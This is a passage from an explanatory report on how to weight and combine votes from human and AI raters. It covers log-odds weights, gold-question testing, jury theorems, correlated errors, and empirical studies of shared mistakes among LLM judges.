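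exp(−(8/n) × (Σ(pᵢ − 1/2)²)²),

even if each rater has answered only one gold question. With 100 raters of competence 0.7 the bound is 0.28, and with 400 it is 0.006.

In a small panel, poorly estimated weights can make the pooled judgment less accurate than a simple majority. If each rater's weight is linear, meaning estimated competence minus 1/2, then a single gold question gives every rater a weight of +1/2 or −1/2, which reverses the vote of anyone who missed it. Five raters of competence 0.7 would then be right with probability 0.65, compared with 0.84 under a simple majority. Linear weights also give too little influence to an outstanding rater. When competences are known, the resulting loss of accuracy seems small, and Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that it never exceeds 1/16, or about six percentage points.

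*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* measures how strongly raters agree on a comparison using even flatter weights, proportional to the reliability score itself. These weights prevent a rater whose score is high by luck from dominating, but they give strong raters too little influence, as Li's accuracy-weighted votes do.

Bayesian smoothing avoids infinite weights without flattening the scale. The developer adds α imaginary right answers and β imaginary wrong ones to each rater's record, which gives a rater with k right answers out of m the weight

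log((α + k)/(β + m − k)).

If α and β describe the pool correctly, no other use of the same votes and test scores is more accurate on average. The smoothed estimates are also unbiased in the sense that Bai and colleagues require. Li's formula sets both to 1. For a pool whose accuracy averages about 0.7, α = 7 and β = 3 would be more sensible. A rater who scores five out of five then gets a weight of log(12/3) = 1.39, the weight of a rater with accuracy 0.8, and one who scores two out of five gets 0.41 instead of a negative weight.

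Smoothing hardly matters when there are plenty of test items. In Li's JudgeBench experiment, with up to 175 labelled pairs per judge, smoothed and raw log-odds weights both gave 73.9% accuracy.

### How many gold questions are enough

Berend and Kontorovich compared the rules in simulations with panels of five. In a case they chose to make linear weights look as bad as possible, raw log-odds weights became the best after about 13 gold questions per rater. When they drew competences evenly between 0 and 1, raw log-odds weights overtook linear ones after about 60 questions, and smoothed weights were better than both throughout.

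They also proved a general condition. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated log-odds weight is within ε of the correct one if each rater answers m gold questions, where

m × min(p, 1 − p) ≥ 3 × log(4n/δ)/s², with s = (√(4ε + 1) − 1)/4.

The panel's probability of error is then at most δ + exp(−(2Φ − εn)²/(8Φ)), where Φ is the committee potential and ε must be smaller than 2Φ/n.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For five raters at 0.8, with ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 3,800 questions each and guarantees only that the error is below 0.81, while the true error of such a panel is about 0.06. A normal approximation suggests that about 260 questions would keep all five weights within 0.4 of their correct values. Another of their theorems uses only the observed scores, so a developer can check whether it applies, but it is no less demanding. Five raters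 would need 2,500 questions each to guarantee that the developer will both trust the weights and be wrong no more than 10% of the time.

The condition is more useful for showing which raters need the longest test. The number of questions it requires grows only with the logarithm of the panel's size, but is inversely proportional to a good rater's error rate. A rater with a competence of 0.99 therefore needs 20 times as many questions as one at 0.8. The raters with the largest weights also have the least certain weights. After m questions, the standard error of the log-odds weight for a rater of competence p is roughly 1/√(mp(1 − p)). With 100 questions, this is 0.25 at a competence of 0.8 and 1.0 at 0.99.

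### When equal weights are safer

If three raters have competences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a simple majority is right with probability 0.788. Under the correct log-odds weights, the best rater decides every case, because that rater's weight of 1.39 exceeds the other two combined (0.85 + 0.41), and accuracy rises to 0.800. A developer who knew the competences should therefore use weights.

Suppose the developer has only five gold questions per rater. The developer uses Li's smoothing, ignores anyone who gets fewer than three right, and tosses a coin to break ties. Scores of three, four and five give weights of 0.29, 0.92 and 1.79. Averaged over all the scores the raters could get, the panel is right with probability 0.757, which is 3.1 percentage points below the simple majority.

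Testing lowers accuracy because luck on the test often gives one rater more weight than the other two combined. This happens when the scores are five, four and three, for example, and the top scorer may well be the 0.6 rater. Smoothing with α = 7 and β = 3 brings the weights closer together and raises accuracy to about 0.78, which is still slightly worse than not testing anyone.

When forecasters average several numerical forecasts, equal weights often give smaller errors than estimated "optimal" ones, a finding known as the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes Smith and Wallis's 2009 explanation that, if the best weights are nearly equal, the errors made in estimating them can outweigh the benefit of using them. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), Elliott later calculated the largest possible gain from the best weights and found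 that it was often too small to make up for estimation error. The same trade-off applies to weighted votes, but an error in the weights can change the outcome only if it is large enough to change which groups of raters form a majority.

Equal weights do poorly when raters differ a lot and the developer has enough data to tell them apart. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulated six AI judges with independent errors. Equal votes were nearly as good as estimated weights when the judges were strong and similar, but could be substantially worse when they varied. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) tested real language models on questions with known answers and estimated the weights without using those answers. Averaging the models' answer probabilities with equal weights was right 71.4% of the time, and the estimated weights raised this to 76.9%.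 Most of the gain came from questions where some model had the right answer but it was not the clear favourite. Majority voting got 6.2% of those right, while the weighted method got 55.5%.

A developer can find out which situation applies by comparing equal and estimated weights on items that weren't used to estimate the weights. As *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) notes, weights chosen and tested on the same data appear to help more than they do. In the three-rater example, a rater with competence 0.6 who got all five questions right by luck would look perfect if tested on those same questions.

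### Errors that do not average out

In very large groups, random errors in the weights matter little. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, studied weights that rise with competence but contain random error, with a minimum of 1 so that nobody loses their vote. If some share of the voters are better than chance, and the weights rise steeply enough and are accurate enough, the group's accuracy almost surely tends to 1 as the group grows, even if the average voter is worse than chance.

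Suppose 20% of voters have a competence of 0.8 and the rest 0.4. With equal weights, the wrong answer wins in a large group, because average competence is only 0.48. If the better voters get, on average, twice the weight of the others, each voter adds an expected 0.2 × 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08 to the margin for the right answer, even if individual weights are far off.

Weights estimated from gold questions can make a panel less accurate if the questions favour one group of raters. In 1979 the researcher Janice Scheuneman defined a test question as unbiased if people of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever group they belong to. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces how test designers have used this idea. Suppose all raters have a competence of 0.7 on the real work, but the gold questions rely on American legal terms, so American raters get 90% of them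 right and everyone else 70%. On a panel of one American and two others, the weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The American therefore decides every item, and accuracy falls from 0.784 with equal weights to 0.700. More gold questions of the same kind would make the developer more confident in these weights without correcting them.

The usual check for biased questions may not reveal the problem. Test designers often use the total score to measure ability, then look for single questions on which people from different groups with the same total score perform differently. This can expose one odd question about American law, but if the whole test favors the same group, the total score is biased too.

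Selecting people for real knowledge can also backfire. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, discuss proposals to give the vote only to citizens who pass a test of political knowledge. They accept that knowledge makes a person more likely to vote correctly, but argue that knowledgeable citizens may still be less likely to do so than others. Strong partisans, for instance, have more reason to learn the candidates' positions and may also interpret the evidence with more bias. Similarly, statin users can have a higher risk of heart disease than non-users, even though statins lower the risk, because the people who take them are those already at high risk.

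A rater test could have this effect if, say, the people who know most about a technology also tend to be enthusiasts who overlook its faults. Equal weights may not prevent it either, because the pool of raters may already contain too many enthusiasts. Ingham and Wiens say that their argument gives no reason to prefer universal suffrage, and *Are there demographic objections to democracy* replies that the same reasoning produces parallel objections to democracy.

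Ingham and Wiens doubt that anyone can settle the matter for elections, because people reasonably disagree about which option was correct. A developer is better placed on factual tasks. If experts establish the correct answers to a random sample of the real items, the developer can compare each group's accuracy on that sample with its score on the gold questions, and lower the weights of any group that did better on the gold questions.

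## How shared errors limit a panel of raters

Log-odds weights correct for differences in competence, but they can't help when the whole panel makes the same mistake. Adding raters doesn't help if they make that mistake too. How much accuracy a panel loses depends on how often its members err together and why.

### Why raters who never communicate err together

Raters' errors can be correlated even when secret voting stops them from influencing one another's verdicts. Anything that affects several raters' judgments can make them all right or all wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these common causes include shared evidence, shared ways of thinking (such as a common language or method) and shared circumstances such as noise or heat. When one rater is wrong, it is more likely that a common cause is misleading people, and so that the others are wrong too.

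In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks economists at the end of 2007, each in isolation, whether a recession is imminent. If the evidence makes the banks look much healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will get the answer wrong. They may also all be wrong because they interpret the evidence with the same mistaken theory.

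Raters of AI outputs can make the same errors because they all see the same two outputs. An invented citation that looks genuine can fool all of them. They also follow the same instructions, and if these call for thorough answers, many raters may choose the longer output even when the extra material is false. AI judges may have learned the same mistakes from shared training data.

Errors can coincide even when nothing in the outputs is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in their handbook chapter that one answer is usually easier to recognise than the other. If guilt is easier to detect than innocence, jurors will tend to be right together when the defendant is guilty. The same happens with the position-biased raters from the earlier example, who are right 90% of the time when the output shown first is better and 60% when it is not. Suppose the developer picks the order at random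 but shows everyone the same order. Each rater still has a competence of 0.75, but two raters are both right with probability (0.9² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.585, compared with 0.5625 if they were independent, which gives an error correlation of 0.12. The developer could remove this correlation by drawing a separate random order for each rater.

### Copying an opinion leader

*Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) introduced two models of dependence between voters. In the opinion-leader model, each voter copies the leader's judgment with probability π and otherwise votes independently. On a rating panel, the "leader" might be a suggested answer that the interface shows to every rater, or a language model whose outputs helped train several AI judges.

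Suppose the leader and the raters all have competence p. A rater is then right with probability π + (1 − π)p when the leader is right and (1 − π)p when the leader is wrong. Each rater's average competence is still p, despite the copying. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that the correlation between two votes is π², the probability that both raters copy the leader, because the votes are linked only in that case.

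When the leader is right, a large panel almost certainly is too. When the leader is wrong, the panel can still outvote the copied mistake if (1 − π)p is more than one half, which means

π < 1 − 1/(2p).

Below this threshold, the panel's accuracy tends to 1 as it grows. Above it, a very large panel is right only when the leader is, so its accuracy tends to p, the accuracy of a single rater. For raters with a competence of 0.8, the threshold is copying the leader 37.5% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.14. At a competence of 0.6, it is one time in six, or a correlation of only 0.028.

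Karge also gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for voters who choose among several options and differ in competence. For 100 voters, five options, an average lead of 0.3 for the right option over any other, and a 10% chance of copying a leader who is right half the time, this minimum is only 0.48. The actual accuracy could be much higher.

### Pairwise correlation and the effective number of votes

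A developer can measure how often raters err together even without knowing why. In 1992 Krishna Ladha proved a jury theorem that uses only the correlations between pairs of voters. These correlations also give the effective number of votes.

Suppose each of n raters has competence p and every pair has error correlation ρ. The variance of the number of right votes is

np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

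The first term on the left comes from the individual votes and the second from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the *share* of right votes, p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. For m independent votes, that variance would be p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, the number of effective votes, m, approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, a panel of 11 has 5.5 effective votes, a panel of 101 has 9.2, and no panel can reach 10. With the average correlation of 0.39 reported in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the limit is about 2.6. The nine judges already had 2.2, so adding hundreds more with the same average correlation would add less than half a vote. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found similar limits for sources that give numerical estimates.

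Ladha's theorem, as Arrhenius and Markström state it, puts a lower bound on the majority's accuracy:

accuracy ≥ d²/(d² + σ²).

Here d is the expected number of right votes minus n/2, and σ² is the variance of that number. For raters who are all alike, this is the same as

accuracy ≥ (p − 1/2)² / [(p − 1/2)² + p(1 − p)/m],

where m is the effective number of votes. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.02, the bound rises towards 0.905 as the panel grows. With ρ = 0.2 it never reaches one half, so it doesn't even show that the panel beats a coin toss.

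*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) uses this kind of bound to argue that less correlation between a language model's different "roles" makes their majority vote more accurate. Less correlation does improve the bound, but it doesn't always improve the accuracy. Take three raters with p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2. Any two of them are both right with probability 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.532. As Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, notes, the pairs do not determine how often all three are right. Call that probability t. The majority is right with probability

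3 × 0.532 − 2t,

and t can be anywhere from 0.364 to 0.496. The majority's accuracy can therefore be as high as 0.868 or as low as 0.604, while three independent raters would reach 0.784.

In the best case, any errors on a comparison come from either one rater, whom the other two outvote, or all three, where the third error does no further harm because two are enough to lose the vote. In the worst case, the three are never all wrong, but exactly two are wrong on 39.6% of comparisons, so the majority is wrong on that share.

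Berg's *Condorcet-Jury-Theorem and the Reliability of Majority Voting* (1996) uses a model in which all the dependence between raters is pairwise, and finds that a larger group need not be more reliable when correlation is fairly strong. If three raters are independent and each is correct with probability p, their majority vote is more accurate than a single rater by p(1 − p)(2p − 1). A correlation of ρ between each pair reduces that gain by 3ρp(1 − p)(2p − 1), so for any p between one half and 1, three raters are less accurate than one when ρ exceeds 1/3.

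### A competence that varies between comparisons

Some comparisons are harder than others for everyone. Suppose all raters have the same competence on any one comparison, that it varies from one comparison to the next, and that their errors are independent once the comparison is fixed. Two raters are then both right with a probability equal to the average *squared* competence. This is larger than the square of the average competence by exactly the variance, so

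ρ = (variance of competence)/(p(1 − p)),

where p is now the average competence.

Researchers often let competence follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average competence is a/(a + b) and the correlation is 1/(a + b + 1). For three raters, Zhang derives the majority's accuracy from this model:

p(p + ρ(1 − p))(3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1))/(1 + ρ).

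At ρ = 0 the formula gives Condorcet's value, 3p² − 2p³, and the result falls steadily to p as ρ rises to 1. With a = 3 and b = 1, average competence is 0.75 and ρ is 0.2. A majority of three raters has an accuracy of 0.800, compared with 0.844 if the raters were independent. A very large panel reaches 0.875, because competence is above one half on 87.5% of comparisons. Zhang applied the formula to three language models that gave stock tips. Their errors were so similar (ρ = 0.96) that the majority was no more accurate than the average model.

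Berg also used an urn model to study contagion. The urn starts with three white balls and one black. Each voter in turn draws a ball, votes correctly if it is white, and returns it with another ball of the same colour. Each vote makes the next one more likely to match it. The votes nevertheless have exactly the same probabilities as in the beta model with a = 3 and b = 1, where voters don't influence each other. A developer therefore can't tell from the votes alone whether the raters copied one another or found the same comparisons hard. Keeping raters apart would prevent copying, but they could still make the same mistakes on hard comparisons.

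### Evidence that misleads everyone

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, trace shared errors to shared evidence. In Condorcet's model, each juror gets a separate clue about the truth. In theirs, the truth produces a single body of evidence, which all the jurors see but may read differently. Each juror has a probability above one half of reaching the best possible reading, the one an ideal observer would give. But even that reading can be wrong, as when the wind carries an innocent person's hair to a crime scene.

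As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the same verdict as the ideal observer. The majority's accuracy therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. More jurors can correct careless readings of the evidence without adding any new evidence.

Suppose a panel's evidence points to the better output on 90% of comparisons, and each rater independently reads that evidence correctly with probability 0.8. A rater is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, since a rater who misreads misleading evidence picks the better output. A majority vote of eleven raters is right with probability 0.891, and a panel of any size stays below 0.9. To do better, the developer would have to change what the raters can see, for instance by letting them look up citations or run the code.

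This model also shows why a high correlation isn't always a bad sign. If training raises the chance of a correct reading from 0.8 to 0.95, a single rater's accuracy rises from 0.74 to 0.86, and the accuracy of a panel of 11 rises from 0.891 to 0.900. The error correlation also rises, from 0.17 to 0.61, because the trained raters make few errors of their own and most of their remaining errors are shared. The effective number of votes therefore falls from 4.1 to 1.6, and a developer who chose panels by that number would prefer the untrained raters, even though they are less accurate.

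Shared bias can also make a unanimous verdict very weak evidence. Zhang models each judge's answer as the sign of a shared signal plus a shared bias plus noise. As the bias grows, the judges nearly always agree, and their unanimous answer is right only as often as the answer they favour is right. If nine raters always choose the longer output, and the longer output is better 60% of the time, their unanimous verdict is right 60% of the time. A developer who assumed the raters were independent, each with a competence of 0.6, would calculate a 97% probability that the verdict was right.

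### The tension between independence and competence

One way to handle shared errors is to hold their common causes fixed. The Conditional Jury Theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, describes each decision by a set of facts x. It assumes that, given any x, the voters' errors are independent and every voter has the same competence, which is above one half. As in Condorcet's theorem, the majority then becomes more likely to be correct as the group grows, with a probability that approaches one.

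A choice of x that makes either the competence premise or the independence premise plausible usually makes the other implausible, although the two don't contradict each other. If x includes only which output is better, the competence premise is plausible, because raters are probably right more often than not whichever output that is. But their errors still depend on one another through everything else they share. If x also includes every common cause, such as a convincing false citation, independence becomes plausible, but most raters will be wrong for some values of x.

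High average competence does not prevent this. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half the problems are easy and half difficult, and every voter is right with probability 0.99 on the easy ones and 0.49 on the difficult ones. Average competence is 0.74, yet a very large group is right only half the time because it gets every difficult problem wrong. Accuracy falls slowly as the group grows, because 0.49 is close to one half. By a normal approximation, it is still about 0.71 with 101 voters and 0.63 with 1,001.

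Dietrich and Spiekermann replace the competence premise with a weaker one, which they call a tendency to competence. For any amount ε, voters' competence must be 1/2 + ε at least as often as it is 1/2 − ε. Competence may be 0.3 on some problems, for example, as long as it is 0.7 on at least as many. All voters must still have the same competence on a given problem, and their errors must be independent once the common causes are fixed. Under these premises, larger groups are at least as reliable as smaller ones, but their accuracy tends to

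P(competence > 1/2) + 1/2 × P(competence = 1/2).

This is the competence-sensitive jury theorem. Its limit is below 1 unless the voters are always competent.

The earlier formula for adding two voters shows why reliability grows. Adding a pair to a group of 2m + 1 changes accuracy in proportion to (p(1 − p))ᵐ⁺¹ × (2p − 1). The first factor is the same at p = 1/2 + ε and p = 1/2 − ε, while the second has the same size but the opposite sign. The pair therefore raises accuracy on problems with p = 1/2 + ε by as much as it lowers accuracy on problems with p = 1/2 − ε. If the first kind of problem is at least as common as the second, average accuracy across the two can't fall.

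In one illustration, voters' competence is 1 on 10% of problems, 0.8 on 20%, 0.6 on 35%, 0.4 on 20%, 0.2 on 10% and 0 on 5%. A single voter is right 57% of the time, and a majority vote is right 58.7% of the time with three voters and 61.2% with 11. As more voters are added, accuracy approaches 65%, the share of problems on which competence exceeds one half.

The theorem is also relevant to whether raters should talk before they vote. Discussion makes votes dependent, so it seems harmful under Condorcet's premises. In this theorem, what the raters learn from one another becomes part of the shared evidence, so discussion doesn't violate the independence premise. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that discussion is valuable if it makes raters more competent. It could also spread a mistake, so the benefit depends on whether the raters exchange good information.

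### A panel that finds some comparisons misleading

Suppose raters are right with probability 0.8 on 90% of comparisons and with probability 0.3 on the other 10%, perhaps because the worse output makes a false claim with great confidence. Their average competence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If their errors were independent, 11 raters would have a majority accuracy of 0.966. In fact the majority is right with probability 0.988 on the ordinary comparisons and 0.078 on the misleading ones, which gives

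0.9 × 0.988 + 0.1 × 0.078 = 0.897.

The error rate is 10.3%, three times what the developer expected. Almost all the errors are on the misleading comparisons, where adding raters makes an error more likely. Accuracy rises to 0.902 with 19 raters, then falls towards 0.900 as more are added. The competence-sensitive theorem doesn't rule out this decline, because competence is sometimes 0.3 but never 0.7.

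The formula for adding two raters explains the peak. Each new pair gains accuracy on the ordinary comparisons in proportion to 0.9 × 0.16ᵐ⁺¹ × 0.6 and loses it on the misleading ones in proportion to 0.1 × 0.21ᵐ⁺¹ × 0.4. At first the gain is larger because ordinary comparisons are much more common. But the gain shrinks faster than the loss, since the panel soon gets nearly all the ordinary comparisons right. Once the panel has 19 raters, each new pair lowers its overall accuracy.

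The effective number of votes predicts the accuracy of 11 raters well but fails for large panels. The error correlation is 0.0225/0.1875 = 0.12, so 11 raters have 5.0 effective votes, and five independent raters with a competence of 0.75 have an accuracy of 0.896. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/0.12, or about 8.3. Seven independent raters would reach an accuracy of 0.929 and nine would reach 0.951, but the panel's actual limit is 0.900. The effective number measures how much the share of correct votes varies, not how often that share falls below one half. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) also treats a large group of correlated classifiers as 1/ρ independent ones, but notes that using this to estimate accuracy abuses the central limit theorem, whose conditions no longer hold.

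Other causes can produce the same competence and the same correlation with quite different results.

| What the raters share | Competence | Error correlation | 3 raters | 11 raters | Limit for very large panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0 | 0.844 | 0.966 | 1 |
| A bias towards the output shown first | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.810 | 0.877 | 1 |
| Misleading comparisons | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.828 | 0.897 | 0.90 |
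| A leader they copy 34.6% of the time | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.818 | 0.865 | 0.75 |

The raters in the second row are right 90% or 60% of the time, depending on which output comes first. Both rates are above one half, so a large enough panel overcomes the bias. In the last row, the raters copy the leader slightly more often than the threshold of one third, and a huge panel is no more accurate than one rater. A developer who measured only competence and correlation could not tell whether adding raters would eventually make the panel almost perfect or bring its accuracy back down to that of one rater.

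### How correlation cancels the gain from weighting

Suppose two raters have a competence of 0.8 and always give the same answer, while three others have a competence of 0.7 and err independently. With equal votes, the pair wins if at least one of the three agrees with it. When the pair is right, this has probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. When the pair is wrong, all three others must be right to overrule it, which has probability 0.7³ = 0.343. The panel's accuracy is

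0.8 × 0.973 + 0.2 × 0.343 = 0.847.

Log-odds weights give each member of the pair 1.39 and each of the other three raters 0.85, which in effect counts the pair's single opinion twice. The pair's total of 2.77 exceeds the others' 2.54, so the pair decides every comparison and accuracy falls to 0.800.

If all five raters had been independent, the weights would have been correct but would have raised accuracy only from 0.887 with equal votes to 0.891. The developer risks losing 4.7 percentage points to gain 0.4. If the other three raters stay independent, equal votes become the better choice once the correlation between the two strong raters exceeds about 0.07. Some voting rules allow for such correlations, but they need an estimate of how the raters' errors coincide as well as of their competences.

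Even with perfect estimates, weighting cannot correct an error that every rater makes. If they all choose the worse output, it wins under any positive weights the developer assigns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total, so no positive weights could have raised the panel's accuracy above 94.9%. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

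### When shared errors do less harm

The ceiling of 1/ρ applies only if each new rater is as correlated with the existing raters as they are with each other. Suppose raters work in teams of five, with an error correlation of 0.5 inside each team and none between teams. The effective number of votes is then n/3, which has no ceiling. If competence is 0.7, Ladha's theorem guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.86 for 100 raters and 0.98 for 1,000. Adding a new team here improves accuracy far more than enlarging an existing one.

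A panel can also avoid the limit set by shared evidence if each rater gathers new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient. Raters who each write their own tests for a piece of code come close to this, although they may all forget to test the same unusual input. According to the encyclopedia, the supply of independent evidence is probably never unlimited, but a panel of ten doesn't need it to be.

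Negatively correlated errors, where one rater is more likely to be right when another is wrong, are better for a panel than independent errors. Suppose one rater favours the first output and is right 90% of the time when that output is better and 60% of the time when the second is better. Another rater has the opposite bias. If both see the outputs in the same order and each output is equally likely to be better, each rater has a competence of 0.75 and their error correlation is −0.12. With a third, unbiased rater of the same competence, the majority is right with probability 0.855, compared with 0.844 for three independent raters. Replacing the second rater with one who shares the first's bias would lower the probability to 0.833.

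Arrhenius and Markström describe an extreme case in which exactly a bare majority of the voters is right every time, with every such majority equally likely. For three voters, this means that two are always right and one is always wrong. Each voter has a competence of only 2/3, but the group never errs. (Arrhenius and Markström add that Ladha's bound tends to 0 here as the group grows. That seems to be a slip, because the number of right votes never varies, so σ² is 0 and the bound is exactly 1.)

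The average correlation among n raters can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), because the variance of the number of right votes can't be negative. The minimum is −0.5 for three raters and −0.1 for 11. A developer who knows the raters' biases can aim for negative correlation by pairing raters whose biases point in opposite directions, but a false claim that convinces both raters will still make them both wrong.

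## How correlated human and AI raters are in practice

To measure how much raters' errors coincide, researchers need every rater's verdict on the same items and a reliable answer for each. This is easiest with AI judges, which are cheap enough to run on thousands of items.

### A panel of nine AI judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine language models from seven developers as judges. Each labelled 1,000 items from three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, which come with fixed answers.

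| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

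The last row comes from a simulation that gave each judge its measured error rates but drew every vote independently. On MNLI the judges are right 67.5% of the time on average. With two options, a majority of nine independent judges of that accuracy would be right about 87% of the time. The simulated accuracy is 94% because MNLI has three options, so the wrong votes are split between two labels and the right label can win with fewer than five votes.

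Even unanimity was weak evidence that a label was correct. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. On the other 29, they all chose the same wrong label, which independent judges of this quality would almost never do.

Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the error correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

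The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the best available at the end of 2026.

### What weighting could and could not recover

Weighting votes by accuracy barely changed the results, even though the weights were based on known answers. This was partly because the judges' weights were nearly equal. On MNLI, the best judge was right 71.8% of the time and the worst 64.4%, so the best judge's vote counted only 1.11 times as much as the worst judge's. Log-odds weights for three options would have raised that ratio to 1.27, which is still too small to change many decisions.

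On SNLI, where the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points, steeper weights might have helped more, but the study didn't test log-odds weights. Its evidence therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. Log-odds weights gained about 3.5 points on the larger panels in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*. Weights based on the correlations between the nine judges raised accuracy to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it to 86.2% on AlphaNLI.

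The best single judge did as well as the panel on MNLI and better on the other three datasets. But finding that judge requires items with known answers, and the study picked it on the same items it used for the comparison. The 0.2-point difference on MNLI is well within chance variation, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, but the 6.5-point difference on SNLI is too large to be chance.

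Dropping any one of six judges also made the MNLI panel more accurate, with the largest gain, 1.3 points, coming from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study mistakenly cites a 1996 paper by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks as predicting that correlated voters can make a panel less accurate in this way. That paper is about strategic voting, specifically whether voters have reason to vote according to their own evidence. Still, either correlation or unequal competence can cause this loss of accuracy.

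### Different developers, similar mistakes

In the nine-judge panel, using models from different companies did little to avoid shared errors. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency in a much larger set of models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions had more options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if wrong answers were random.

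Accuracy predicted this agreement better than a shared developer did. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. The questions that better models still get wrong seem to be the same hard or misleading ones.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not error correlations, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. On a two-way comparison the figure would always be 100%, because there is only one wrong answer.

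Kim and colleagues also graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. The model serving as judge overrated weaker models because errors they shared with it counted as correct, and it underrated stronger models because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the judge had made a mistake.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared newer judges with small open-weight ones on the same 400 RewardBench comparisons.

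| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The most accurate panel, made up of GPT, Claude and Grok, had the fewest effective votes. Its judges had an average error rate of only 8%, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Each judge made only about 30 errors, so the correlation is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.68.

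Adding weaker models to the panel increased the effective number of votes but did not make its majority vote more accurate than that of the three strongest judges. However, on 300 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. The three strongest judges individually averaged only 71% on that dataset, so they had no large advantage in accuracy for the weaker models' votes to reduce.

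Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why variety may achieve so little. If two raters accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and these errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two raters each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but lowering each rater's error rate to 15% and leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

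The two correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues, who measured them within and across model families. They used simple classifiers trained to distinguish true from false based on the models' internal activity, not the models' written answers. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced shared false acceptances from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, but raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

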